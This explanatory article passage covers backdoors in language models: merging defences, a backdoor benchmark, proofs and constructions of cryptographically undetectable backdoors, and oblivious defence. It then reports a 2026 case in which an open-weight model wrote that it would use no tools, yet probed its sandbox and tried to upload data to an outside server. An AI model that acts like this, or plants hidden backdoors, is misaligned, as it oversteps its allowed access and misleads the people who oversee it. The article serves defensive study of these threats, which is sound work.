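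Merging requires little or no training. The defender averages the weights of the suspicious model with those of another model built on the same base. Write $\theta_0$ for the base, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ for what the two models learned in fine-tuning, and $\Delta$ for the backdoor in model A. Then

$$\frac{(\theta_0 + \tau_A + \Delta) + (\theta_0 + \tau_B)}{2} = \theta_0 + \frac{\tau_A + \tau_B}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

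Halving the backdoor's weights can disable it completely. Suppose a negative review contributes −4 to a classifier's score for "positive" and the trigger contributes +6. The total is +2, so the classifier calls the review positive. Halving the trigger's contribution brings the total to −1, and the classifier correctly calls the review negative. Real networks aren't this linear, but *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) found that merging a backdoored model with others cut attack success rates by about 75% on average, in models from BERT to Llama 2 and Mistral. The other models don't all have to be clean, because different backdoors dilute each other.

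The same equation shows that merging fails if the poison was already in the base model, because both models then contain $\Delta$ and the average keeps all of it. Merging can therefore help against a backdoor in a stranger's fine-tuned upload, but not against one planted by 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of their shared base model.

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each paper used its own backdoors, models and measures. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark from 2025, was built to make such comparisons fairer. It provides a standard procedure for training and testing, includes seven defences, and covers eight attack strategies, seven scenarios and six model architectures in more than 200 experiments. The attacks include data poisoning, weight poisoning, and changes to a model's hidden states and written reasoning, so a defence designed for one kind of attack can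 be tested on the others.

In a benchmark, however fair, researchers know the trigger, so they can measure how often the backdoor still works after a repair. A company that has repaired a downloaded model without knowing the trigger can measure only whether the model's normal performance has suffered. It can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed, as in the Llama sleeper agents whose backdoors returned when researchers trained away the pirate style.

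### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Certain tests provably cannot detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

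Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a routine to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the company's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A customer who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The construction works for any model if secure signatures exist. They exist as long as some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which nearly all of modern cryptography assumes.

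Somebody who can read the weights might notice the checking routine. The second construction avoids this, but only for a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. Each feature has the form

$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big)$$

where training is supposed to draw the vector $g$ at random and then learn only how to weigh the features. The dishonest company picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g$ so that $g \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts the cosine by half a turn:

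$$\phi(x + s) \approx \cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b) + \pi\big) = -\phi(x)$$

Every feature changes sign, so the classifier's decision flips. To anyone who doesn't know $s$, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Distinguishing the two would require solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Even with all the weights and the training data, the customer can't find the backdoor.

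Scanners can still be useful, because the proof for readable weights covers a particular training method, not language models trained by gradient descent. It also requires the attacker to control the training, and an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages can't choose the random numbers used in it. But the proof does mean that no scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea closer to language models by building a cryptographic check into a Transformer. A defender with the weights may notice something odd but still can't work out an input that activates the backdoor.

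A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by never showing the model the attacker's input. In the simplest case, the correct function $f$ is linear, so for any random $r$

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The defender queries the model at $x + r$ and at $r$, then subtracts the second output from the first. If $r$ is uniformly random, then so is $x + r$, and neither query carries the trigger that the attacker put into $x$. The backdoor therefore remains in the model but no longer has any effect. If the model is wrong on 0.1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, even for an $x$ that the attacker designed.

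The paper extends this to some more complicated functions, but the defender always needs to know that the correct answers have this kind of structure. No similar rule connects the sentiment of a review to the sentiment of two random strings of words. For text, paraphrasing an input before classifying it is only a crude equivalent.

### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same model that Fogel and colleagues had backdoored through its memory, showed behavior that looked like a backdoor. The Canadian AI company Cohere published the case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. People had downloaded the model more than three million times since August, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

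Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

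Such calls were rare, at fewer than one in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal detection rule when Cohere ran it again. Cohere estimates that a service with 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such calls a week (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of these, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) recounts critics' objection that this steered the model towards the behaviour. The jump to 92% supports their objection, since a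 half-written download command nearly always continues with an address. However, the model made its original attempt without being given part of a command to complete.

Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own test in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the recorded command 64 times, cutting it off just before the destination and letting the model fill in the rest. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model produced 52 different hosts, some of them local or invalid. In another replay, swapping the order in which the command checked for two transfer programs changed how often a network request followed.

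A backdoor built to send data to one server should have made the model name that server far more consistently in the replays, so they are good evidence against the simplest kind of backdoor. They are weak evidence of how often the model starts an upload without being asked, because each replay began after the model had already decided to run a command. If the model starts such an upload in one of every 100,000 runs, a tester would need about 300,000 fresh runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

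Cohere's re-run, which gave a normal answer, is similarly ambiguous. If the prompt had contained the trigger for a backdoor that works 90% of the time, there would have been only a one-in-ten chance of a normal answer. But the rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining worked on only 1.8% of single tries, and a single re-run would nearly always miss a backdoor that weak.

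The behaviour also has a plausible innocent explanation. Developers train agents in simulated computers, where probing the network may sometimes help to complete a task, and agents can repeat that habit elsewhere. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that its own models had picked up strange habits this way. Cohere released its records, and one early sceptic who read them found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere had a commercial interest in the story because it sells competing models to governments, though this doesn't change what the records contain. Alibaba had not commented by October 27.

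A planted backdoor and a bad habit can produce the same command. To tell them apart, investigators would need a trigger that reliably causes the upload, or training records that show where the behaviour came from, and outsiders had neither. In the meantime, Wes recommends withholding broad permissions from the model, which a company can do without knowing the cause. An agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files, so blocking its outgoing connections doesn't interfere with its work.
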